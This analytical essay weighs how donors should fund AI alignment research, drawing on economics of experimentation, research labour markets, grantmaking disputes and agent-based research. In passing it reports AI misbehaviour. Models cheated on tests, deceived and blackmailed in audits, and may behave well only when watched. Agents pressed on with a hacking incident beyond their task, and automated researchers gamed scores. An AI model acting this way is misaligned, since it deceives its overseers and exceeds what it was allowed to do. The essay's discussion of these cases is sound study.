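When N players share their results and act as one, N replaces the 1 in the formula, and with ten players the cut-off drops to one twelfth. Starting from a belief of 50%, the group would do about 3.5 times as much unsuccessful work as a lone player before giving up. Players who act separately do less than the group would, because each would rather the others ran the experiments. If they all follow the same strategy, none experiments below the lone player's cut-off of one third, however many players there are. Alignment funders who can read one another's results have the same incentive to leave the experiments to others.

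Solving alignment is more like winning a single prize than earning a stream of income. For a project that can succeed only once, *Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu) says to continue as long as the believed probability that the project is feasible, p, times its success rate if feasible, λ, is at least the cost of a unit of work, c. If success is worth v, the condition is pλv ≥ c.

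In the earlier example, a percentage point of success was worth $10 billion, so certain success is worth $1 trillion. Suppose a person-year costs $250,000 and a solution, if one exists, takes 25,000 person-years on average. The donor should then continue until their belief that a solution exists falls to about 0.6%. Starting from 50%, that would take 127,000 person-years of failure. If the same money could produce $3 of value per dollar in another cause, the cut-off rises to 1.9%, which takes about 99,000 person-years. With stakes this high, the deadline is likely to arrive before failure alone justifies stopping.

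In some models, stopping is never right. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, assume that at most one project out of many can succeed and that researchers try the cheapest projects first. Each failure makes the remaining projects more likely to succeed, so researchers who planned to stop at a project only just worth its cost would find, on reaching it, that a few more were worth trying. The search therefore continues until it succeeds, but more and more slowly because the remaining projects cost increasingly more. Benkert and Letina warn outside funders that what looks like a researcher's stubbornness may be a sensible response to past failures. Unlike donors to alignment research, however, the researchers in their model face no deadline.

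### A bad approach or a hard problem

A failed project may mean that the approach was wrong or that the problem is hard. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The team spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise AI on hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Leike doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the available test tasks do not benefit from reasoning. If so, the failure reveals little about either the methods or the problem.

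Wu models this ambiguity. A solver can spend resources to think up new approaches and divides effort among the existing ones. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and only valid ones can succeed, quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. A solver who knows how hard the problem is does best by giving each approach a fixed amount of effort, then dropping it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to dropped approaches.

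In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if the problem is easy. The solver works on approach A for 1.06 units of time, then on approach B for the same amount of time. Putting these numbers into Wu's formulas gives the following beliefs.

| | A is valid | Problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
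| At the start | 75% | 50% |
| After A fails | 41% | 60% |
| After B fails too | 43% | 69% |

B's failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and therefore that A failed because it needed more time. But success also comes more slowly on a hard problem, so A's expected success rate stays almost the same, while that of a new approach falls by about 7%. Since a new approach also costs money to start, the solver goes back to A and B for a while before trying a third.

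A funder with several research agendas should therefore make it easy to restart the ones it closes, for example by keeping their code and data and staying in touch with people who understand them. If several agendas stall at once, the funder should attribute this more to the difficulty of the problem than to flaws in each agenda. In Wu's model, the more approaches the solver has already tried, the more effort it gives every approach before starting another.

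If hard problems are solvable but take longer, the solver never stops looking for new approaches. After enough failure, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed, and work on flawed approaches gives no evidence about how hard the problem is. If hard problems are impossible, the solver eventually stops looking for new approaches.

Researchers may also explore less widely than their funder wants. When they do the work of thinking up new approaches but receive only part of the reward, they stay with each approach too long. Promising a larger reward for early success encourages them to try new approaches sooner. But as failures make everyone more pessimistic, the funder may need to raise the reward to keep them exploring, so under the best contract the funder sometimes tolerates early failure.

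### The value of finding out

Unsuccessful research is a slow way to learn whether alignment is tractable. A study of that question can be worth more than direct work if it changes where later money goes.

Suppose a funder will spend $10 million now and $100 million in two years. The funder thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is within reach, in which case each dollar of research is worth $20, as in the earlier example. Otherwise research is worth nothing. Another cause is certain to return $5 per dollar, and none of these returns diminish.

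Without further information, alignment research is worth an average of $6 per dollar, so the funder should spend everything on it. The first $10 million produces $60 million of expected value, and the later $100 million produces $600 million.

Now suppose the first $10 million pays for a study that reveals the truth. There is a 30% chance that the later money goes to research worth $2 billion, and a 70% chance that it goes to the other cause and produces $500 million. The average is $950 million. The study therefore adds $350 million, almost six times as much as direct work would have, though a less reliable study would add less.

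| Chance that the study is right | Expected value of the later $100m | Gain from the study |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $950m | $350m |
| 80% | $790m | $190m |
| 60% | $630m | $30m |
| 50% | $600m | $0 |

The study beats direct work if it is right more than about 64% of the time. Its value also depends on how unsure the funder was beforehand. If the funder was already 90% confident that alignment is within reach, even a perfect study would add only $50 million, compared with $180 million from direct work.

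The donor with only $10 million will have no money left to redirect and must rely on others to act on the result. If the study is right 80% of the time, there must be at least a 32% chance that the funders who control the $100 million will follow it.

Learning as much from failed research as from the 80%-accurate study would take far more work. An unfavourable result from the study lowers the credence that alignment is tractable from 30% to about 10%. If alignment is tractable and a solution takes 25,000 person-years on average, about 35,000 person-years of research would have to fail to lower the credence as much.

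### Research on difficulty itself

Supporters of this kind of research argue that measuring how hard alignment is may be much easier than solving it. One proposed measure is the time humanity would take to build human-level AI if it waited until it was 95% confident of safety, divided by the time it will take on its present course. The view that alignment is trivial implies a ratio of about 1, while the views of many of the most worried researchers imply 2 or more. Researchers could narrow that range by turning each side's arguments into predictions about small systems and testing those predictions.

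The most developed tool for this is the model organism, an AI model that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study it. Because they built in the fault, they know what a successful detection or repair would look like. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends using model organisms to study dangers that ordinary models do not yet show. Hubinger adds that model organisms can provide evidence that the hard problems are real, which may persuade others to invest.

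Evidence that alignment is very hard would make alignment research look less worthwhile, but it would still be valuable as a case for stopping dangerous development.

The main doubt is whether any study could be right 64% of the time. Past attempts to find tests on which optimists and pessimists disagree have had little success. Also, although producing a failure in a small model proves that it can happen, not producing one doesn't prove that larger models are safe.

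Another way to estimate difficulty is to solve the easier problems first and see how quickly that goes, but this works only if difficulty rises smoothly. Researchers who make today's models behave well by checking their outputs may learn little about models whose outputs nobody can check.

### Reading the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The formulas above all assume that people recognise a solution when they have one. Alignment has no signal that shows when a solution has been found, because a method can seem to work simply because models are still too weak to expose its flaws. Much of the recent dispute over how hard alignment is concerns whether current methods seem to work for this reason.

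Leike was worried in early 2025 because several models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, had cheated on programming tests or deceived people. By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. In these audits, the Claude models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 behaved much better than those from May. Simple additions to the training data had cut one category of harmful behaviour, which included blackmail, to almost zero.

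Models that recognise a test might behave well only during the test. Leike's team removed a set of training data that had made one model more aware of being tested. The final version was less aware and better behaved, so Leike thinks awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He still describes the work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models do.

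Hubinger, who works at the same company, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned but thinks they provide little evidence about the hard cases. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three causes of misalignment would be catastrophic. By November 2025, only one of the three had undergone a real test with a good result.

| Cause of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Position in November 2025 |
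|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself | 5–10% | now 1–5%, as larger models had not become agents this way |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | it had happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks, such as running a business, rewards seeking power | 20–25% | hardly tested, because companies had done little such training |

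Hubinger lowered his estimate for the cause that researchers had tested, but remained most worried about the one they hadn't tested. This is a sound way to update, because good results are evidence only against theories that predicted bad ones.

Garriga-Alonso finds the same record more encouraging. According to Transformer, he thinks the problem has turned out milder than people feared, since researchers can get it wrong repeatedly, survive and learn from each mistake. He expects each aligned model to help align a slightly more capable successor, and thinks Anthropic should carry on while outsiders find other work. Hubinger agrees that using models to align their successors is the main hope, but fears that a misaligned model could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself.

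Leike and Hubinger also differ over how much humans have to solve. Leike thinks people only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and more trustworthy, which can then work out how to align superintelligence. Hubinger supports that plan but warns that aligning the AI researcher may require solving some of the hard problems. He also warns that a race between companies may leave the AI researcher too little time.

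Events later in 2026 weakened the case that even the easy problems are under control. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the independent AI evaluator METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but continued. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

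The more confident a donor is that current AI models already reveal the hard problems in alignment, the more good audit results should lower their estimate of the marginal return on research. Suppose such results had a 90% chance of appearing if alignment will be solved anyway. If it won't be, they had a 30% chance if current AI models already reveal the hard problems, and a 90% chance if those problems appear only in stronger models. A donor who finds these last two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability that alignment will be solved anyway from 30% to 39%. Under the four models used earlier, this lowers the marginal return on research by about 13%. A donor who is sure that current AI models reveal the hard problems should lower it by about 38%, and one who is sure they don't should leave it unchanged.

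### Arguments that alignment is impossible

Some recent papers try to settle the question by proof. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that safe AI systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, and that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Yao counts a system as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input, and assumes that the error rate society will accept falls towards zero as AI becomes more capable. Yao extends the results to small nonzero errors, but they still concern the worst case.

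Neither result implies that researchers must fail. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so it may reach even a very rare kind of system, just as a ball easily rolls to the lowest point of a valley. A problem that is intractable in the worst case may also be manageable for the systems people build.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no method of reinforcement learning from human feedback can simultaneously represent the values of the whole world's population accurately, resist almost all manipulation and remain computationally practical. Their proposed workarounds include representing about 30 core values, such as human rights, and testing about 100 realistic threats instead of every conceivable one. A company that only wants its models to do what their developers and users intend has less need to represent the values of everyone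 on Earth.

Großmann surveys many such results and concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation an AI system might face. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. He also considers alignment work an important, though endless, way to control risk.

These theorems therefore justify a high credence that alignment is out of reach if success means proving that a system is safe on every input, but they are much weaker evidence if success means making a catastrophe unlikely. If Großmann is right that the work never ends, then the difficulty D is not a single threshold, and the lack of a final solution is little evidence of how much the next dollar would reduce the risk.

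## How money becomes research: people, mentors and grantmakers

Even if alignment is solvable, a donor's money helps only if it turns into useful research. The calculations so far have assumed that $10 million buys 40 person-years at $250,000 each. But a grantmaker has to choose a project, the project has to hire people, and the new staff need guidance from experienced researchers. A shortage of grantmakers, people to hire or mentors can leave money unspent or waste part of it.

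A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year without a steep fall in the quality of what it buys. Above that amount, each dollar buys less research. Neglectedness separately affects how much each extra unit of research is worth.

### A production function with mentors

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs produces. Let R be the number of researchers, C their computing power and M the time that experienced researchers spend guiding them. With invented exponents, research output Q could be:

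Q = R<sup>0.5</sup> × C<sup>0.2</sup> × M<sup>0.3</sup>

In this model, 1% more researchers raise output by about 0.5%, and 1% more mentor time raises it by about 0.3%. Doubling researchers, mentor time and computing together doubles output. The inputs complement one another, so an extra researcher achieves more with a good computer and an attentive mentor.

Donors can pay for researchers and computing power fairly quickly, but they can't buy the ten years of experience a mentor has. If mentor time stays fixed while spending on researchers and computing power rises by a factor of x, research output rises by a factor of x<sup>0.7</sup>, so ten times the spending produces about five times the research.

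That formula is generous, because it allows enough beginners to make up for any shortage of mentors. A stricter version is:

Q = 1 / (0.7/x + 0.3/m)

Here x is the quantity of researchers and computing power, and m is the quantity of mentor time, both relative to today. If m stays at 1, output cannot exceed 3.3 times today's level. The table shows the return on the next dollar for both versions, as a percentage of its starting value.

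| Spending on researchers and computing | Output, generous version | Return on next dollar | Output, strict version | Return on next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 81% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 66% | 2.1 | 28% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 50% | 2.7 | 7% |

In the strict version, at four times today's spending, 10% more researchers and computing power raises output by 3.5%, while 10% more mentor time raises it by 6.1%. Each 1% of extra spending on researchers and computing adds about 0.37% to output, so if the average person-year of research still costs $250,000, the donor's $10 million adds the equivalent of 15 person-years instead of 40. With the rocketry limit and five-year deadline used earlier, the gift raises the chance of success by about 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.03.

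### When research money raises pay

A bigger research budget doesn't always pay for more researchers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts by noting that if researchers are the only input, spending equals their number multiplied by their average wage. If the number of trained scientists doesn't respond to wages, employers with more money can only bid against one another for the same people, and the whole increase goes into pay.

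In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) looked for this effect by comparing American scientists' wages with government research spending. During the military build-up of 1980–84, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates suggest that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. As a rough guide, an employer with 11% more to spend on physicists could hire only about 4.5% more of them at the higher wage.

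Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research funding achieves may be 30–50% too high. The same correction would cut the donor's 40 person-years to between 27 and 31. Higher wages also make research more expensive for employers who receive no government money, so public funding displaces some private research. An alignment grant that pushes up salaries could raise costs for every other alignment group.

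The supply of researchers is more flexible over longer periods, partly because people can move between countries. Romer reports that American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural sciences and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. The number going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Alignment organizations can also recruit from machine learning, a much larger field, but they have to compete with what AI companies pay.

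Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, found that individual American firms can't hire as many inventors as they want at the going wage, and that large employers have the most power to hold wages down by hiring fewer. Suppose a laboratory pays ten researchers $200,000 each and has to offer $210,000 to attract another. If it raises the others' pay to match, the eleventh researcher costs $310,000 a year, including $100,000 in rises for the other ten. A donor who divides a gift by the average salary will therefore overestimate how many researchers the gift can add.

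### What happened when a budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government increased the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, or by 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of such research. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) traced the effects through records of applications, awards and jobs. The figures below are for new projects seeking the NIH's standard grant to an individual scientist's laboratory.

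| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

The NIH's total spending on these awards roughly doubled between 1997 and 2003. The number of awards rose by only 30%, while their average size rose by 59% before adjusting for inflation. Some of the extra money in each award may have paid for more staff or better equipment rather than higher prices.

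In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a general-audience essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the same two economists report that American biomedical publications kept rising but did not accelerate much. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and publication counts can miss improvements in quality. The evidence is therefore consistent with a poor return on the extra money but doesn't prove one.

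The clearest damage came when the growth stopped. The government held the budget roughly flat, and by 2007 inflation had cut its real value by about 11%. Scientists who feared losing their laboratories submitted more applications, and the success rate for new projects fell by a third between 2003 and 2006. During the doubling, laboratories had hired many more postdocs (early-career researchers on temporary contracts), while the number of scientists leading laboratories had barely changed. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20–30% of those in the 2000s to do so.

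A research field that expands quickly needs many recruits at first and far fewer once it reaches its target size. This follows from a model that economists use for investment in machinery. Applied to research, the number of researchers this year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new entrants. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, a tenth leave each year, and funders want 1,500. To reach that number in one year, the field must recruit 600 people, but it then needs only 150 a year. If it instead adds 100 researchers a year for five years, recruitment peaks at 240 before falling to 150, which means that far fewer people train for jobs that soon disappear.

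Fast growth is also disruptive in itself. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that building five laboratories at once causes more than five times as much disruption as building one. If disruption rises with the square of yearly growth, adding 100 researchers a year for five years causes a fifth as much disruption as adding 500 in one year.

The economists' advice to grow gradually is less convincing for a field with a deadline. In the example, growing slowly yields 1,000 fewer researcher-years over the five years. A donor who expects an early deadline might accept the disruption of faster growth to get that work done in time. The economists also suggest setting aside money to support laboratories when budgets level off, and alignment funders could do the same with part of a windfall.

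### The cost of changing direction

A field can grow through hiring, but funders can also pay established scientists to change topic. The economist Kyle Myers studied how much this costs using the NIH's requests for applications, which offer money for research on topics the agency has chosen. He measured how similar each request was to scientists' earlier work, then estimated how that similarity and the money on offer affected whether they applied.

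Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft in which Myers estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. He called a change of that size small in practice.

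Based on those two numbers, the starting level is about $330,000 a year. At these prices, $10 million would pay for 30 scientist-years on familiar topics but only 7.5 on topics one standard deviation away.

The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) makes redirecting scientists look like better value than the earlier version did. It still finds large switching costs, but also finds that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than cover those costs.

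For alignment, this suggests that a call for proposals will attract more machine-learning researchers if it is close to what they already do. Tests of how models behave, for example, should be easier to staff than an unfamiliar branch of theory. That is a problem if the hardest part of alignment needs a new way of thinking. However, the NIH applicants had laboratories and reputations tied to their topics, while a student choosing a first topic has much less to give up. Fellowships aim mainly at such newcomers.

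### Many fellows, few mentors

The best-known alignment fellowship is MATS, originally called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about 12 weeks. Its first cohort had five fellows, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows had worked with more than 100 mentors over the previous four years, so one summer's cohort now has about as many mentors as those four years combined.

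The number of mentors can therefore grow quickly, but their available time may not, because many also have research jobs at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. MATS supplements mentors' time by employing research managers. According to *Applying to MATS*, these managers hold regular check-ins, help with stalled projects and comment on research plans. A good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so a programme can recruit them from a wider group.

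Newcomers are plentiful by comparison. MATS has admitted about 4–7% of applicants to recent cohorts of around 100, which implies 1,400 to 2,500 applications per cohort. Many other AI safety fellowships admit fewer than 3%. Research fellowships expect a combined total of about 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, roughly twice the 1,100 staff counted at AI safety organisations in September 2025. Employers short of senior staff look for recruits who can already work with little supervision, which many fellows can't yet do.

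Most MATS fellows stay in the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reported that about 80% were working directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area. MATS's latest figure is that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS's *Winter 2026* page reports that, in recent cohorts, the programme accepted roughly 80% of fellows who applied for a further 6 to 12 months of funding.

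These figures don't show how many people MATS added to the field, because a programme this selective admits many who would probably have found alignment jobs anyway. If 90 people from a cohort of 120 (75%) end up in the field, but 60 of them would have done so without the programme, it adds 30 people. It may also make the other 60 better researchers, or get them started sooner.

MATS offers each fellow in its current programme a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power, up from $15,000 and $12,000 in summer 2026. At the new rates, the donor's $10 million would cover stipends and computing for about 230 fellows, but not housing or staff. At the summer ratio of fellows to mentors, 230 fellows would need about 190 mentors, nearly twice as many as the largest cohort so far has had.

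### The dispute over grantmakers

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, argued that Coefficient Giving had too few people to place the roughly $1 billion in AI grants it expected to make that year. He thought a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

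Grantmakers can answer proposals, renew existing grants, or identify a need for a new organisation and find someone to found it. The last option takes far more staff time per dollar. Muehlhauser's team had moved towards it and had closed an open call for proposals to make room.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that so much staff time was necessary. He named five organisations, including MATS and the evaluator METR, that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use. He noted that the fund hires temporary evaluators who distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Alexander argued that if this method works, Coefficient Giving should be able to copy it, and if it does more harm than good, the fund should stop using it.

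Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave several reasons why good ones might still lack money:

- They may want other funders, so as not to depend on Coefficient Giving.
- They could use more money well, but not as well as Coefficient Giving's other options.
- Their ability to spend more may be recent, and staff can't reassess every organisation every few months.
- They may be waiting for a review.

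He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, whereas the new hires would spend most of their time developing strategy and creating organisations. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

Both positions can be partly right. If the five organisations took $10 million each, they would absorb $50 million, or 5% of the year's expected total. Alexander's examples show that some money could move quickly, but not that the other 95% could. But two of Muehlhauser's four explanations are shortages of staff time, which a quicker review could relieve without new hires.

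Marcus Abramovitch used headcounts to question whether grantmakers are in short supply. He divided his projection of 1,400 people in AI safety by an estimated 50 full-time grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker. Since a typical organisation has about ten staff, that is roughly three organisations each. Many of those workers are at companies or government bodies that don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the ratio should instead count people who could work in AI safety if they had funding. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and suggested that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers should do the projects themselves.

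The number of existing workers is a poor guide to how many grantmakers the field needs, because it doesn't show how much money they would have to allocate. Dividing $1 billion among 50 grantmakers gives $20 million each, even before counting other funders' money. The same $1 billion would pay for 4,000 person-years at $250,000 each, nearly three times Abramovitch's estimate of the whole workforce. To spend that much every year, the field would have to grow, pay more or buy a lot of computing power.

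There were also plenty of applicants for the grantmaking jobs. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but later told rejected candidates that it had received over 1,500. Muehlhauser said that some of his team's generalists had joined straight from university, so long experience wasn't essential. But the organisation turns down people it doesn't consider a strong fit, partly because its managers have little time to train them. Several commenters replied that it should hire more managers or accept slightly weaker candidates if the alternative was leaving millions of dollars unspent.

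Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants. More grantmakers would then help only if they could create good new projects. Scher wanted much more evidence that they can, since building a field is usually hard. Muehlhauser reported strong success with this approach but gave no figures, and he was advertising for staff at the time.

The value of another grantmaker also depends on what would happen to the money otherwise. Suppose a new grantmaker directs $30 million to projects that produce $2 of value per dollar. If the money would otherwise have produced nothing of value, the grantmaker adds $60 million. If it would have gone a year later to projects that produce $1.80 per dollar, the grantmaker adds $6 million.

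### A model of the coming backlog

Much more money may be coming. Pierre Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled how much could reach AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. The model starts with the value of their shares, then allows for how much they can sell, how much of that they pay out each year and how much of the payout goes to AI safety.

In the main scenario, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost flat until 2035. The 2028 figure is 31 times Chuzeville's estimate of $0.22 billion for 2025. But the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028, or 4.2 times the 2025 figure. Unspent money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032. From 2033, the field can spend the full yearly amount, and by 2035 it could spend $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what is available.

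Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and the result depends largely on three assumptions. The sudden jump comes from assuming that both sources can sell large amounts of stock in 2028. That may be too late for one of them, because Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. It may also be too early if share prices fall or the founders keep their shares.

The yearly total also depends on the share of its money that each source gives to AI safety. Chuzeville values the founders' pool at $78.3 billion and assumes it supplies $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7%. The OpenAI Foundation's pool is $221.5 billion and supplies $3.17 billion a year, or 1.4%. If the founders gave at the foundation's rate, total funding would be about $4.3 billion a year instead of $6.84 billion.

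The size of the backlog depends most directly on how fast absorptive capacity grows. Chuzeville's figures for 2028 and 2035 imply average growth of about 49% a year. In the table's simplified version, funding stays at $6.84 billion and capacity grows at a steady rate from $0.92 billion in 2028.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Capacity catches up | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2037 | $38bn |
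| 50% | 2033 | $22bn |
| 100% | 2031 | $14bn |

The model's starting point may be too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to spend $1 billion or more in 2026, which is already more than the model assumes the whole field can absorb in 2028. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Chuzeville uses a narrower definition of AI safety. If the field could absorb $2 billion in 2028 and capacity grew by 50% a year, the backlog would be about $11 billion, half as large as in the middle row.

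Funders can invest backlogged money or spend it on raising capacity, so a backlog isn't necessarily a waste. But a small donor's extra $10 million for ordinary alignment grants in 2028 might only add to the backlog. In that case, the donor would do better to pay for something that lets the field use its other money sooner.

### Ways to raise absorptive capacity

Training mentors addresses the shortage most directly, but slowly. Suppose 75% of a cohort of 120 fellows stay in the field, and a fifth of those can supervise others after three years. That cohort would produce 18 mentors, enough for about 22 more fellows at the summer 2026 ratio. Hiring senior academics is quicker, but involves the switching costs that Myers measured. Research managers may be the cheapest short-term option because they free up existing mentors' time. If AI systems take over much of the junior researchers' work,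 experienced judgement could become even scarcer.

New organisations create jobs for people whom existing groups can't supervise. MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme has a track for founders and people who build the field, and lukeprog reports that many of Coefficient Giving's best founders came from outside its networks. But an organisation with ten staff, each costing $250,000, spends $2.5 million a year. It would take 400 such organisations to spend another $1 billion a year. A new organisation also adds less than it seems to if its founder was already a productive mentor elsewhere.

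Prizes need less staff time per dollar because the funder doesn't have to choose who does the work. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight led 26 teams to spend more than $100 million between them, over ten times the prize money. The benefit to a donor is smaller if the teams would otherwise have spent their money on equally useful work, and people without savings or investors may be unable to compete. A prize can also go unclaimed. The Google Lunar X Prize expired without a winner after teams had invested more than $420 million in pursuit of it.

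A prize also needs a result that judges can recognise. They could check whether a team has reproduced a published experiment or built a tool to a given specification. Nobody could yet judge whether a team had solved alignment itself, so prizes suit checkable tasks better than open-ended research.

Regranting means giving independent people smaller budgets to distribute. It brings in evaluators who know different researchers and won't take a full-time grantmaking job. Peter Slattery, commenting on Muehlhauser's appeal, suggested starting people with very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who choose well, which would also train future grantmakers. But legal and administrative costs depend more on the number of grants than on their size. If each grant costs $5,000 to process, dividing $100 million into 1,000 grants costs $5 million, compared with $50,000 for ten grants. Independent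 evaluators may also lack private information about applicants unless larger funders share it.

The fastest option is to check proposals less carefully. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, said in June 2026 that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. Whether they should depends on the value of the money they would otherwise leave unspent. Suppose a grantmaker has $30 million. Careful checking would lead to $10 million of grants that produce an average of $3 of value per dollar, while quick checking would lead to $30 million of grants that produce an average of $1.50. The careful approach produces $30 million of value and leaves $20 million unspent, while the quick approach produces $45 million of value. Quick checking is better only if the unspent money would produce less than 75 cents of value per dollar when someone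 eventually spends it. If weak projects also lower the standards of the whole field, the quick grants are worth less than $1.50 per dollar, which strengthens the case for careful checking.

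## Buying research from AI systems, and when to spend

Training a mentor takes years, but a donor can rent more computing power almost immediately. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If agents can do alignment research, a donor can buy research effort without waiting for anyone to finish a fellowship. The return on a dollar then depends on how much useful work an agent does for its price, and on whether people can tell its good work from its bad.

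### Agents on problems with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2026 on a small version of a central alignment problem: how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labelled training examples, often wrongly. The agents had to find a way for a stronger model to learn from those labels and still outperform the weak one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

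Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing power.

At $250,000 for a 2,000-hour year, a human researcher costs $125 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, their labour cost about $14,000, so the agents got a far better result for roughly the same money. The donor's $10 million would buy about 455,000 agent-hours at the agents' hourly rate, compared with 80,000 human hours.

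The result was less impressive outside the original task. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another leading method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways that no researcher had predicted, and some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Agents that chose their own research directions soon converged on a few ideas, so nine agents can be worth much less than nine independent researchers.

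*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed ways to train a model out of each fault and tested them on public benchmarks. For all ten, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts.

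The study also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so the optimiser's curse inflates it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against the $150 paid to the researchers, but the $4 covers only the use of the language model, not the computing power for training.

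In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of Opus 4.8's gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This gives some support to the hope that each model can help align its successor. However, Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of training that worries Hubinger most.

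### Agents in everyday research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents affect the company's daily work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents, without help, completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

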